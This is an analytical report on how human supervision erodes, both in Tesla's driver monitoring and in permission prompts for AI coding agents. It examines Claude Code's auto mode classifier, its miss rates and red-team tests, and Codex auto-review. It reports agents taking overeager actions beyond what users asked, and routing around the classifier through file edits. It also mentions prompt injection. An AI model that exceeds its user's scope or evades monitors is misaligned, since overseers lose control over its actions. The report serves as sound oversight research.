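Distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled in groups A and B, but these figures come from very little driving. In the second half of the month, group B used Pilot Assist on highways for 0.6 hours, so its 24.7% distraction rate amounts to about nine minutes. Group A used it for one hour, and its increase was not statistically significant. Group C provides much more data, about 26 hours over the month, and was distracted roughly a third of the time from the start.

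IIHS said in its summary that all three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. For groups A and B, the figures support this only in the second half of the month. In the first half, both groups were less distracted with the system, perhaps because they were still wary of it.

Group C had the most urgent reminders, introduced in the second update, but was also the most distracted. This doesn't show that the new reminders failed, because group C differed from the earlier groups in other ways that could have affected the result. The researchers recruited it under a different rule, based on weekly highway mileage, and its training emphasized the system's benefits, while the earlier groups heard more about its limitations. Both studies involved older cars, so their percentages are a poor guide to current models. The general finding, that some people soon use the spare attention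 for something else, is less likely to depend on the model year.

### Approving an agent's code and commands

People who supervise AI agents also become more permissive with experience, though it is harder to tell whether they are wrong to. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Each of the 400 reviewers had done at least ten such reviews. When all the reviews are pooled and ordered by the reviewer's experience, the approval rate rises from 27.9% in the earliest tenth to 42.4% in the latest. Comparing the first and second halves of each reviewer's record gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. This is probably the better measure, because very active reviewers may dominate the later part of the pooled data.

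Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. Comments per review fell by 22%, and they fell most among reviewers whose approval rates had risen. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But a reviewer who finds fewer faults will also write fewer comments, even while reading just as carefully. The agents received updates during the period, so reviewers may have approved more of their code because it was better. The researchers had no direct measure of whether it improved.

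An experimenter can avoid this problem by planting a request that the supervisor should certainly refuse. Anthropic did this before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also checked whether the classifier model behind auto mode would have stopped the same commands.

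The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reported that the classifier alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked 6. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
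| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. With the classifier, they would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. This suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognize, although 6 is a small number to reason from.

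Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this decline, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, had proposed the same effect as a hypothesis for others to test. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. If the vendor didn't choose the timing at random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Habituation during the session also can't explain why testers missed about 83% of the commands near the beginning. They may have been habituated before the session, or they may never have been reading the prompts.

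Anthropic's testers also had less to lose than ordinary users, since they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Earlier research on browser warnings suggests that this matters. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 experiment in which 53% of participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those who used their own passwords did. In a later study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had led them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. The testers may therefore have been less careful than people protecting their own files. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, and the commands planted in the test were more obviously dangerous than many real mistakes would be.

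Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because auto mode lets customers run its models for longer without interruption. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, wrote on his blog in August 2026 that he accepted the case against constant prompts but wanted more independent confirmation that auto mode was safe. The experiment compared only responses to dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the testers or the classifier would have stopped. Still, the artificial setting can't easily explain such a large gap between the testers and the classifier. If real users caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would catch about 41% of them, less than half the classifier's rate.

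### Better prompts, fewer prompts or a different supervisor

The experiment is good evidence against the prompts that Claude Code had been using, but weaker evidence against human approval in general, because poor prompts would produce the same result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that uninformative prompts had contributed to 31 of them. A prompt typically shows a command without its effects. For example, someone who approves "python3 setup.py" authorizes whatever code is in that file, which the prompt doesn't display. Even an attentive user couldn't judge that request without opening the file.

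A better prompt would state what will change and whether the user can undo it. Claude Code users already seem to respond differently to more meaningful questions, since they reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This gap somewhat overstates how well plans work as a safety check, because people often reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. Designers could also vary the appearance of risky requests, which slowed habituation in the app-store experiment but did not stop it.

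*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes other ways for companies to support supervisors, such as planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether users catch them, much as Anthropic did, and rotating people between tasks before they tire. It also recommends that whoever approves an action not benefit from it. This is hard for a lone programmer, who both reviews each command and wants the work finished.

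Even improved prompts would take a lot of reading if there were hundreds a day. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. The argument for fewer prompts is that people have limited attention, and reviewing harmless requests leaves less of it for dangerous ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports this with a model in which asking a reviewer who gets tired about more actions can make the outcome less safe, but it did not test the idea on people.

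A rough calculation from Anthropic's figures suggests that even a fairly crude filter could help people stop more dangerous commands. People reviewing every command catch 17% of the dangerous ones early in a session but 5% late in it. If a filter showed them just a few suspicious commands and this kept detection at 17%, it would need to pick out only 30% of the dangerous commands for people to stop as many as they do late in a session (0.30 × 17% ≈ 5%). Picking out more would be an improvement. The calculation assumes that detection fell because of the number of prompts, which the experiment did not establish.

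Fewer alerts might help drivers as well. In about half of the Tesla alerts with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. A sensor that detected a resting hand could prevent many of these false alarms. It could not detect whether the driver was watching the road, so Reagan and colleagues suggest monitoring eyes and hands together.

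Reducing the number of prompts is difficult because someone has to decide which actions no longer need one. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some entirely, with a way to undo mistakes. A company loosens its limits each time it moves an action into the first group, and it needs evidence that the action is low-risk or easy to reverse.

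The remaining option is to replace the human supervisor with a model, as Anthropic did for routine commands. Its classifier blocked far more of the planted commands than people did, and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer. The case for using a model for repetitive checks like these is strong. But the classifier still missed 11%, and a company that supplies both the agent and its supervisor is in effect checking its own product. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends role separation for human reviewers, and the same principle seems to apply to companies, which is a reason for outsiders to repeat the test.

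Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems a business runs on) themselves. This is sensible if such requests are rare and the user has time to examine them, because browser users tended to heed warnings that were rare and accurate. The experiment does not show how well people would review rare requests, since its testers met the dangerous command among many routine ones. Nothing can yet replace the driver in a Level 2 car, so better monitoring and firmer consequences for ignoring it are the more realistic remedies.

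## Usage records of coding agents and their permission settings

Experiments show that people pay less attention to permission prompts over time, and usage records show that many then get rid of the prompts. Claude Code has the fullest public record because Anthropic published figures on users' approvals and settings when it explained why it was changing the default. Nearly all the figures in that record come from Anthropic, though outside researchers have begun to test the system that replaced the prompts.

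### From asking every time to auto mode

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that, under its old default, Claude Code also asked before reading files outside the folder where it started. Users could already avoid many of the prompts by writing allow rules, which approve certain commands in advance, or avoid all of them with the flag that skips permissions. Anthropic then changed the default in stages.

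| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Auto mode becomes available as an option, first on the Team plan |
| August 14, 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| September 25, 2026 | It becomes the default on every plan |
| October 22, 2026 | Anthropic announces that most Claude apps will start in auto mode from the following week on the Pro, Max and Team plans |

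The September date comes from *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026), a Chinese-language beginners' guide. Anthropic's documentation confirms that the default now covers every plan.

People who had already chosen another default keep it, although Claude Code may ask them once whether to switch. Newer versions also add a "Yes, and switch to auto mode" option to the prompts for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), according to Anthropic's documentation. Someone tired of prompts can therefore stop most of them while approving a single command.

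A few changes made permissions stricter instead. Scripts that run Claude Code unattended now start in manual mode unless their author chooses otherwise, and Claude Code refuses any action in these scripts that would need approval. Claude Code also starts in manual mode for organizations that use its settings for US health-privacy law.

### What approvals and settings show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published on March 25, 2026, reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the approval rate was 97%, compared with 61% for plans. Anthropic concludes from these figures that many people approve commands by reflex.

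An approval rate alone can't show that. If 5 of every 1,000 requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them, and someone who never read a prompt would approve 100%. A person who refused 3% of requests at random would match the 97% figure and miss almost every dangerous command. OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves 99.1% of the requests it receives (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). That is higher than the human rate, but it doesn't mean the reviewer is inattentive. To judge a reviewer, we need to know how many of the dangerous requests it refused, so Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is more informative than the company's approval rates.

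The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing. Auto mode also became available between March and August, so the people who still saw prompts in August may have differed from those who saw them in March.

Settings are better evidence of pressure, because a user has to act to change them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules such as allowing any Python program to run. Such rules are nearly as permissive, because a Python program can delete files or send them over the internet. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. Some of those sessions may have run in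 isolated environments, where Anthropic considers bypassing acceptable, so the figure doesn't directly measure recklessness.

Even in bypass mode, Claude Code prompted users before running commands that would delete something like their whole home folder. By November, users could turn that prompt off with a variable called CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS.

Few users seem to choose permissive settings after careful thought. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of a rival permission system, 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. Answers varied more in *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of 107 practitioners. In that survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 22.4% refused blanket permission and wanted to be asked each time. People probably overstate their own care, but the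 old default was still useful to a sizable minority.

Writing rules in advance may not protect users much either. *Let the Agent Do It?* summarizes an experiment from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Those who wrote their own policies blocked less overreach than those who approved each action or relied on automated review. They set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was working, and people then approved most of the overreaching actions.

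An Anthropic study from February 2026 examined how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of the study, adds that interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent in response to a message.

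This suggests that some experienced users change how they supervise instead of giving it up. Once they turn off the approval prompts, they have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad step that they could otherwise have refused. But we don't know whether they interrupted when it mattered. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a forum summary of the study. The growth was smooth across releases of new models, so better models can't fully explain it.

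Anthropic describes this as an accumulation of trust. Organizational drift would look much the same, since there too people relax limits in small steps while nothing visibly goes wrong. The comparison may also overstate how much individuals change, because people who complete 750 sessions were probably more comfortable with the product from the start.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode handles each proposed action in a fixed order.

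1. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which settle most of the actions they match. It suspends very broad allow rules, such as one covering every Python program, for as long as auto mode is on.
2. Actions that only read information, and edits to files in the project folder, go ahead without review. Edits to sensitive files such as Claude Code's own settings are an exception.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests. Its first stage gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.
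4. If the first stage would block the action, a second stage looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the second stage also blocks the action, Claude receives a reason and can try a safer approach. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the user sees prompts again.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approving an action. It leaves out the tool output because a web page or file may contain a prompt injection, which is text an attacker has planted to redirect the agent. A separate program scans the output for such text and warns Claude if it finds any.

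Because some information is withheld from the classifier, it can't determine whether a job belongs to the user when the user says "cancel my job" and Claude picks a job number from a list. When Anthropic included the missing information, the classifier caught fewer overeager actions, possibly because Claude's account of what it was doing influenced the result. Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only the proposed actions. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly requested.

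Anthropic has since tightened some of these rules and loosened others. In March it described "more than twenty" default rules for what to block, and its documentation now lists over forty kinds of blocked action. But the current defaults allow pushing code directly to a project's main branch, which the classifier treated in March as a way of bypassing review. Repeated blocks also used to end a run if no user was present. Now Claude Code refuses the action but lets Claude keep working, so an agent that keeps looking for a way around a block gets more attempts.

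### Error rates

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The two stages together blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the 52 cases. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% and missed 6.6%.

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are overeager. The full system would block about 8 of them and let through about 2. It would also block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions, so about 8 of its roughly 48 blocks would be justified. The first stage alone would miss about 1 overeager action but block about 850 harmless ones. Adding the second stage therefore prevents about 810 mistaken blocks and lets through roughly one more overeager action.

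The 17% figure is based on about 9 missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history.

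*Measuring the Permission Gate*, a study by outside researchers (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested this weakness by giving Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up old files or restarting services. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. Over a third of all actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because Claude made them by editing files in the project folder. The classifier missed 70% of the excessive actions that did reach it. Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, since they chose unusually difficult requests.

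Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated those tasks with newer versions of three products. The automatic checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Claude Code's figure is too uncertain to show whether its classifier had improved since the spring, because it comes from only 24 actions, and the number approved varied between 10 and 16 when the researchers resubmitted them.

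Unstated rules were the common cause of the mistakes. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared nowhere in the user's request or the tools' output, such as a rule to delete only one's own files. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the rule and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and it blocked far fewer legitimate actions. When the agents redid the whole task with the rule stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 attempts.

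A checker can't enforce a rule it hasn't been given, so these results partly depend on how fully the requests stated the rules. They also suggest an advantage of human approval, because users know what they meant even when they didn't write it down. That helps only if users read the approval prompt, and neither study tested people on the same actions. Asking the user what to delete would be a better remedy than approval by either a person or a checker. Auto mode makes such questions less likely because it encourages Claude to keep going without asking for clarification.

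Anthropic also paid two outside firms to attack the system. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, created synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of these attacks had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the Trajectory result mostly reflects the models' own resistance.

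Evidence from a customer, the payroll company Gusto, is weaker still. Gusto found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic cites as a sign that the classifier is "doing real work". But at the March error rate, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block, so Gusto's figure could arise even if the classifier never stopped anything dangerous.

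### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. From May to June 2026, it took sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data, using only those its safety systems had flagged for review. A model scored each session for how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

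Users chose their own mode, possibly according to the task, so the comparison was not randomized. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's own account of three customers, describes an engineer at Gusto who switches from auto mode to checking each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents because they involve more dangerous work, even if manual approval is just as safe as auto mode.

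The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 10 of which caused serious harm, and the systems flagged all of the harmful ones. If they flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic's post gives no flagging rate for either mode. Other differences could make auto mode look worse than it is. For instance, its sessions probably run longer, which leaves more time for something to go wrong.

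The comparison is evidence against the fear that auto mode would cause a large increase in serious accidents, but it can't establish that switching a given user from manual approval to auto mode would cut the risk by more than half. Anthropic could test that by randomly assigning willing users to one mode or the other and counting harmful actions per session.

### Other coding agents and a Windows precedent

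OpenAI faced the same problem with Codex and chose a different default. As of June 2026, Codex ran commands and edited files in the project folder without asking the user, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A sandbox enforced by the operating system made this possible by keeping Codex from changing files outside that folder or using the network. Codex asked only when it needed to go beyond those limits.

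| Setting | Edits in the project folder | Shell commands | Who decides on exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, old default | User approves | User approves | User |
| Claude Code, current default | Mostly no review | Classifier reviews most | Classifier, then the user after repeated blocks |
| Codex, default in June 2026 | No review | No review inside the sandbox | User |
| Codex with Auto-review | No review | No review inside the sandbox | A second AI agent |

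OpenAI released auto-review for Codex in April 2026, about a month after Claude Code's auto mode came out. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without review, and the other 720 would have interrupted a user. The reviewing agent approved 713 of those and refused 7. Codex found another way to continue after 4 of the refusals, so the work stopped only 3 times in 10,000 actions.

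OpenAI's reasons resemble Anthropic's. Some users had switched to full access, and a "sizable minority" inside the company allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had pre-approved a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no restrictions. In synthetic tests, Auto-review refused about 90% of overeager actions.

In August 2026 OpenAI added a startup option that makes Auto-review easier to choose, according to *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026). OpenAI's *Auto-review* correctly stresses that the sandbox and approval policy stay the same and only the reviewer changes. Switching to Auto-review is still a loosening in the sense used here, because people watch less of what the agent does.

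*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes modes in the code editor Cursor and GitHub's Copilot command-line agent that skip every approval, and a Copilot setting that grants permission for a whole session. A user has to select these options, so they show what the companies permit rather than what a new user gets by default.

Competition may have played some part. Claude Code's old default interrupted people more than Codex's did, which gave Anthropic a reason to reduce the prompts. But Anthropic wasn't simply following OpenAI, since it introduced automatic review first and made it the default while OpenAI's documentation still described it as optional. Both companies were responding to users who had already found ways around the prompts, which seems to explain the timing better than competition does.

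Microsoft had a similar experience with Windows Vista, released to the public in 2007, which asked for approval whenever a program or user tried to make a change requiring administrator rights. Many people found the prompts irritating. In Windows 7, released in 2009, Microsoft stopped asking by default when users changed most of Windows' own settings, but still asked when other programs wanted administrator rights. It also let people choose how often to see prompts.

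Developers showed that a malicious program could exploit the Windows 7 exemptions for certain Windows components to gain administrator rights without a prompt. Ji and colleagues found a similar weakness in auto mode, where Claude could use a file edit to do what the classifier might have blocked as a shell command. Claude turned to file edits when the command it expected to use was missing, not to attack anything.

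Microsoft asked people fewer questions but left the remaining decisions to them, which is closer to Codex's default than to auto mode. Anthropic could have relied more on this approach. It had reported that running commands without approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, but it also says sandboxes take effort to maintain and interfere with work that needs network access.

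### Erosion or revision

The main reasons to call the August change a revision are that Anthropic published test results beforehand and that a check replaced the prompts. The change also tightened the limit for some users, because auto mode gives more protection than bypassing every prompt or allowing all Python programs, as they had been doing.

The first evidence for erosion is that Anthropic lowered its standard for auto mode between March and August, partly because users had stopped reading permission prompts. In March, it said auto mode was meant for people who had been skipping permissions and was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action. By August, it was asking whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". Its August post gives no new miss rate for real overeager actions like those it tested in March, and doesn't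 discuss the high miss rate that Ji and colleagues published in April.

Anthropic itself probably gained a lot from the change. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Users at business customers that adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes, though they too had chosen the mode.

The August change looks like a revision for most users of Claude Code, because a default should suit how people actually behave. It is harder to defend for users who did read the prompts, especially on sensitive systems, although they can restore manual approval with one setting.

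The October extension has less support. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but it also says the published data covers only Claude Code. An email can't be taken back once someone has read it, unlike most bad edits to a file. At the health technology company Garner Health, the engineer who manages the platform uses auto mode in every session but configured it not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic would need to publish comparable tests on actions like these before the extension could count as a revision.

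## The driver-assistance record, 2015 to 2026

Carmakers have had to decide since 2015 how closely drivers should supervise automated driving features, and developers of coding agents have only recently faced a similar question. The carmakers' record includes crash investigations, recalls and a jury verdict. Much of it concerns Tesla, which has sold two driver-assistance products. Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD), which costs more, also changes lanes and makes turns. Both are Level 2 systems, and Tesla has always told drivers to supervise them, but it has repeatedly changed how strictly its cars enforce that instruction.

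### Tesla's changes to driver monitoring

| Date | Change | Direction | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Autopilot's steering locks for the rest of the trip if the driver keeps ignoring alerts | Tighter | Tesla announced it |
| December 2023 | A recall adds alerts, checks and one-week suspensions to Autopilot | Tighter | Recall filing |
| May 2024 | In FSD, a camera replaces the steering-wheel reminder when it can see the driver's eyes | Mixed | Release notes |
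| Spring 2025 | FSD tolerates brief glances away from the road | Looser | Owners noticed, and a Tesla vice-president confirmed it |
| December 2025 | Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, says FSD drivers can text in some traffic | Looser, at least in words | Musk's post on X |
| May 2026 | FSD gives fewer alerts | Unclear | Owners' reports |

When Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015, the car measured attention only by the force on the steering wheel, and drivers could go for minutes without touching it. A driver who died in a crash in Florida in May 2016 had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of his trip. Federal investigators found that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. Tesla added the lockout four months after the crash. The crash may well have prompted it, but that is an inference from the dates. In 2021 Tesla began using the camera inside the car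 to check whether drivers were paying attention.

One Twitter user proposed that drivers with over 10,000 miles on FSD should no longer get alerts to hold the wheel, according to Bishop (2023), in *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*. Musk agreed and promised an update, and NHTSA looked into the plan.

The recall at the end of that year made Autopilot stricter. Tesla acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It also restated the rule that drivers are responsible for the car and must keep their hands on the wheel "at all times". The update made alerts more prominent, added checks just after a driver switched Autopilot on, and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla wrote that it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis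 and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation. The recall is therefore good evidence that a regulator can force a company to tighten a limit, but it does little to show that Tesla had changed its mind about the risk.

Five months later, Tesla removed the steering-wheel reminder from FSD for drivers whose eyes the camera could see. Electrek's *Tesla releases update to remove steering wheel nag, shuts down sunglasses loophole* quotes the release notes. If the driver wore sunglasses or a low-brimmed hat, or the cabin was too dark, the car went back to checking the wheel as well. A driver could end a warning by looking at the road again, but continued inattention could lead to a suspension.

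Of the steps that loosened the limits, this one looks most like a revision. A driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, so where the driver is looking is a better sign of attention. But the release notes describe how the camera works and give no results comparing it with the old reminder. Competition may have contributed, since General Motors and Ford already sold hands-free driving systems, but again the timing is the only evidence.

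The motive for the 2025 change is much clearer. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update* reports that owners had complained of warnings for quick tasks such as changing a song. After the update, one owner wrote that the system seemed "significantly less annoying", and Tesla's vice-president for Autopilot AI replied that the change was "much needed". Tesla had left the change out of the release notes. On an earnings call, Musk said that requiring drivers' attention "reduces the value somewhat" and that Tesla would relax the requirement every few weeks or every month. He looked forward to customers being able to sleep in the car, which would make the $99 monthly subscription feel like a bargain.

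At a shareholder meeting that November, Musk called texting at the wheel "the killer app" and said Tesla would allow it within a month or two, after looking closely at the safety statistics. When asked on December 4 whether the latest version of FSD allowed texting, he answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes," according to Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*. Musk had a personal stake in making FSD more attractive because his new pay package included a goal of 10 million active subscriptions.

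It is unclear what changed in the cars. Electrek's *Elon Musk claims Tesla FSD drivers can now text and drive* suggests that Tesla had relaxed monitoring at red lights or in stop-and-go traffic, but this is a guess. In a May 2026 investigation of FSD, reprinted by Carrier Management (2026), Reuters reported that Tesla still had not officially approved texting, so Musk had told drivers they could do something his company's rules forbade.

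The change in May 2026 is even harder to interpret. Early users of FSD version 14.3.3 said it nagged them less, especially in its Standard driving profile, according to the Miami Herald's *Tesla FSD Now Nags Less, And That Has Safety Critics Worried*. But Tesla North's *Tesla Rolls Out Smarter Driver Monitoring With FSD Update in 2026.14.6.7* (2026) reports that the release notes for the same version list "improved driver monitoring system sensitivity", with better eye tracking. Tesla added that this improvement had arrived in an earlier update but had been left out of the notes. Both accounts may be right, since a camera that tracks eyes more accurately would raise fewer false alarms. Tesla may also have given drivers longer to look away. To find out whether it did, outsiders would need to know how long a driver could look away without triggering an alert before and after the update.

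Some owners can defeat the newer monitoring. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes videos of drivers sleeping, working on a laptop and playing a video game, including one who boasted of beating the eye-tracking camera. People post such clips because they are shocking, so the clips are not evidence of how common the behavior is.

The 2025 change looks like erosion because customers had complained, Tesla expected to gain, and it published no evidence that drivers could safely look away for longer. The small, regular relaxations also resemble organizational drift, except that Musk announced the plan in advance. There is little sign that Tesla was responding to a competitor.

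### The manual, traffic law and liability

Tesla's written rules are stricter than its chief executive's remarks. Rogelberg notes that the Model Y owner's manual told drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot features. He reports that FSD, unlike Autopilot, does not require hands on the wheel, but Tesla's *Safety Score* page tells drivers to keep them there while the "Self-Driving system" is engaged. In November 2026, Tesla's website still required FSD drivers to monitor the road.

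Traffic law has not changed along with the software. Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state, with Montana the main exception, and a carmaker cannot waive a state law. A driver who followed Musk's advice could get a ticket even if the car gave no warning.

Liability mostly stays with the driver too. The avsafety essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* says an advanced Level 2 system may be hard to tell apart from a robotaxi, except that its manufacturer holds a human supervisor responsible for safety. Electrek argues that Tesla would have to sell FSD as at least a Level 3 system and accept responsibility for the driving before drivers could legally text while using it.

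Tesla therefore has reason to keep its written limit strict even while it relaxes enforcement. A warning that drivers must supervise helps the company in court, and Reuters found that Tesla often cites such disclaimers when people sue over serious accidents. Less frequent alerts make the product more pleasant to use. In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, the nonprofit European Transport Safety Council argues that drivers shouldn't be held responsible for a car that does nearly all the driving, when nobody has trained them to supervise it and people are bad at prolonged monitoring.

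Juries don't always accept the disclaimers. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a crash in which a car on Autopilot killed a 22-year-old woman and severely injured her boyfriend. The jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, and the company appealed. If the verdict stands, it will give carmakers a financial reason to monitor drivers properly. Tesla has settled several similar cases on undisclosed terms, so the public can't tell how much weak monitoring has cost the company.

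Advertising may create further liability. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a Tesla video of a 93-year-old woman who uses FSD to visit her family. A lawyer quoted in the article points out that slower reactions or failing eyesight make a person more likely to want such a car and less able to supervise it.

### Whether better software justifies fewer alerts

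Tesla has a serious argument for relaxing its monitoring. Musk said strict monitoring led drivers to switch FSD off, adjust something on the screen and switch it back on, which he considered less safe than leaving it running. A more accurate attention-monitoring camera can also avoid unnecessary alerts while still warning inattentive drivers. Drivers also have fewer mistakes to catch if the software improves.

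Fewer mistakes do not by themselves justify fewer alerts, however. If the software makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles and drivers miss a tenth of these mistakes, there will be one crash every 10,000 miles. If an update then halves the number of mistakes, but looser monitoring causes drivers to miss three in ten, there will be one crash about every 6,700 miles. Loosening monitoring is safe only if the number of mistakes falls by a larger factor than the share drivers miss rises.

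Tesla's published statistics can't settle this. Its executives said in 2025 that FSD was ten times safer than a human driver, and the company later claimed seven times on its website. Reuters had 11 traffic-safety researchers review the method, and 10 of them called the result misleading marketing. The largest error was comparing Tesla crashes in which airbags inflated with national crashes that required a tow, many of which are less severe. When a former NHTSA statistician counted only airbag crashes in both groups, the tenfold advantage fell to about threefold.

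Even that figure is too favorable to Tesla. The average Tesla was 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8, and newer cars of most brands have better safety equipment. People also used FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer. Tesla counted a crash against FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before impact, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. Tesla acknowledges on its safety page that its assumptions may make the US average too high or too low. *New Tesla FSD safety data*, an analysis by Koopman, an engineering professor who studies autonomous vehicles, dismisses the whole document as "marketing puffery".

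Even a flawless comparison between people who supervise FSD and people who drive for themselves couldn't show what happens when the people supervising pay less attention. Alexandra Mueller, an IIHS scientist, made this point about texting when she told Rogelberg that the existing safety assessments no longer apply if drivers stop supervising.

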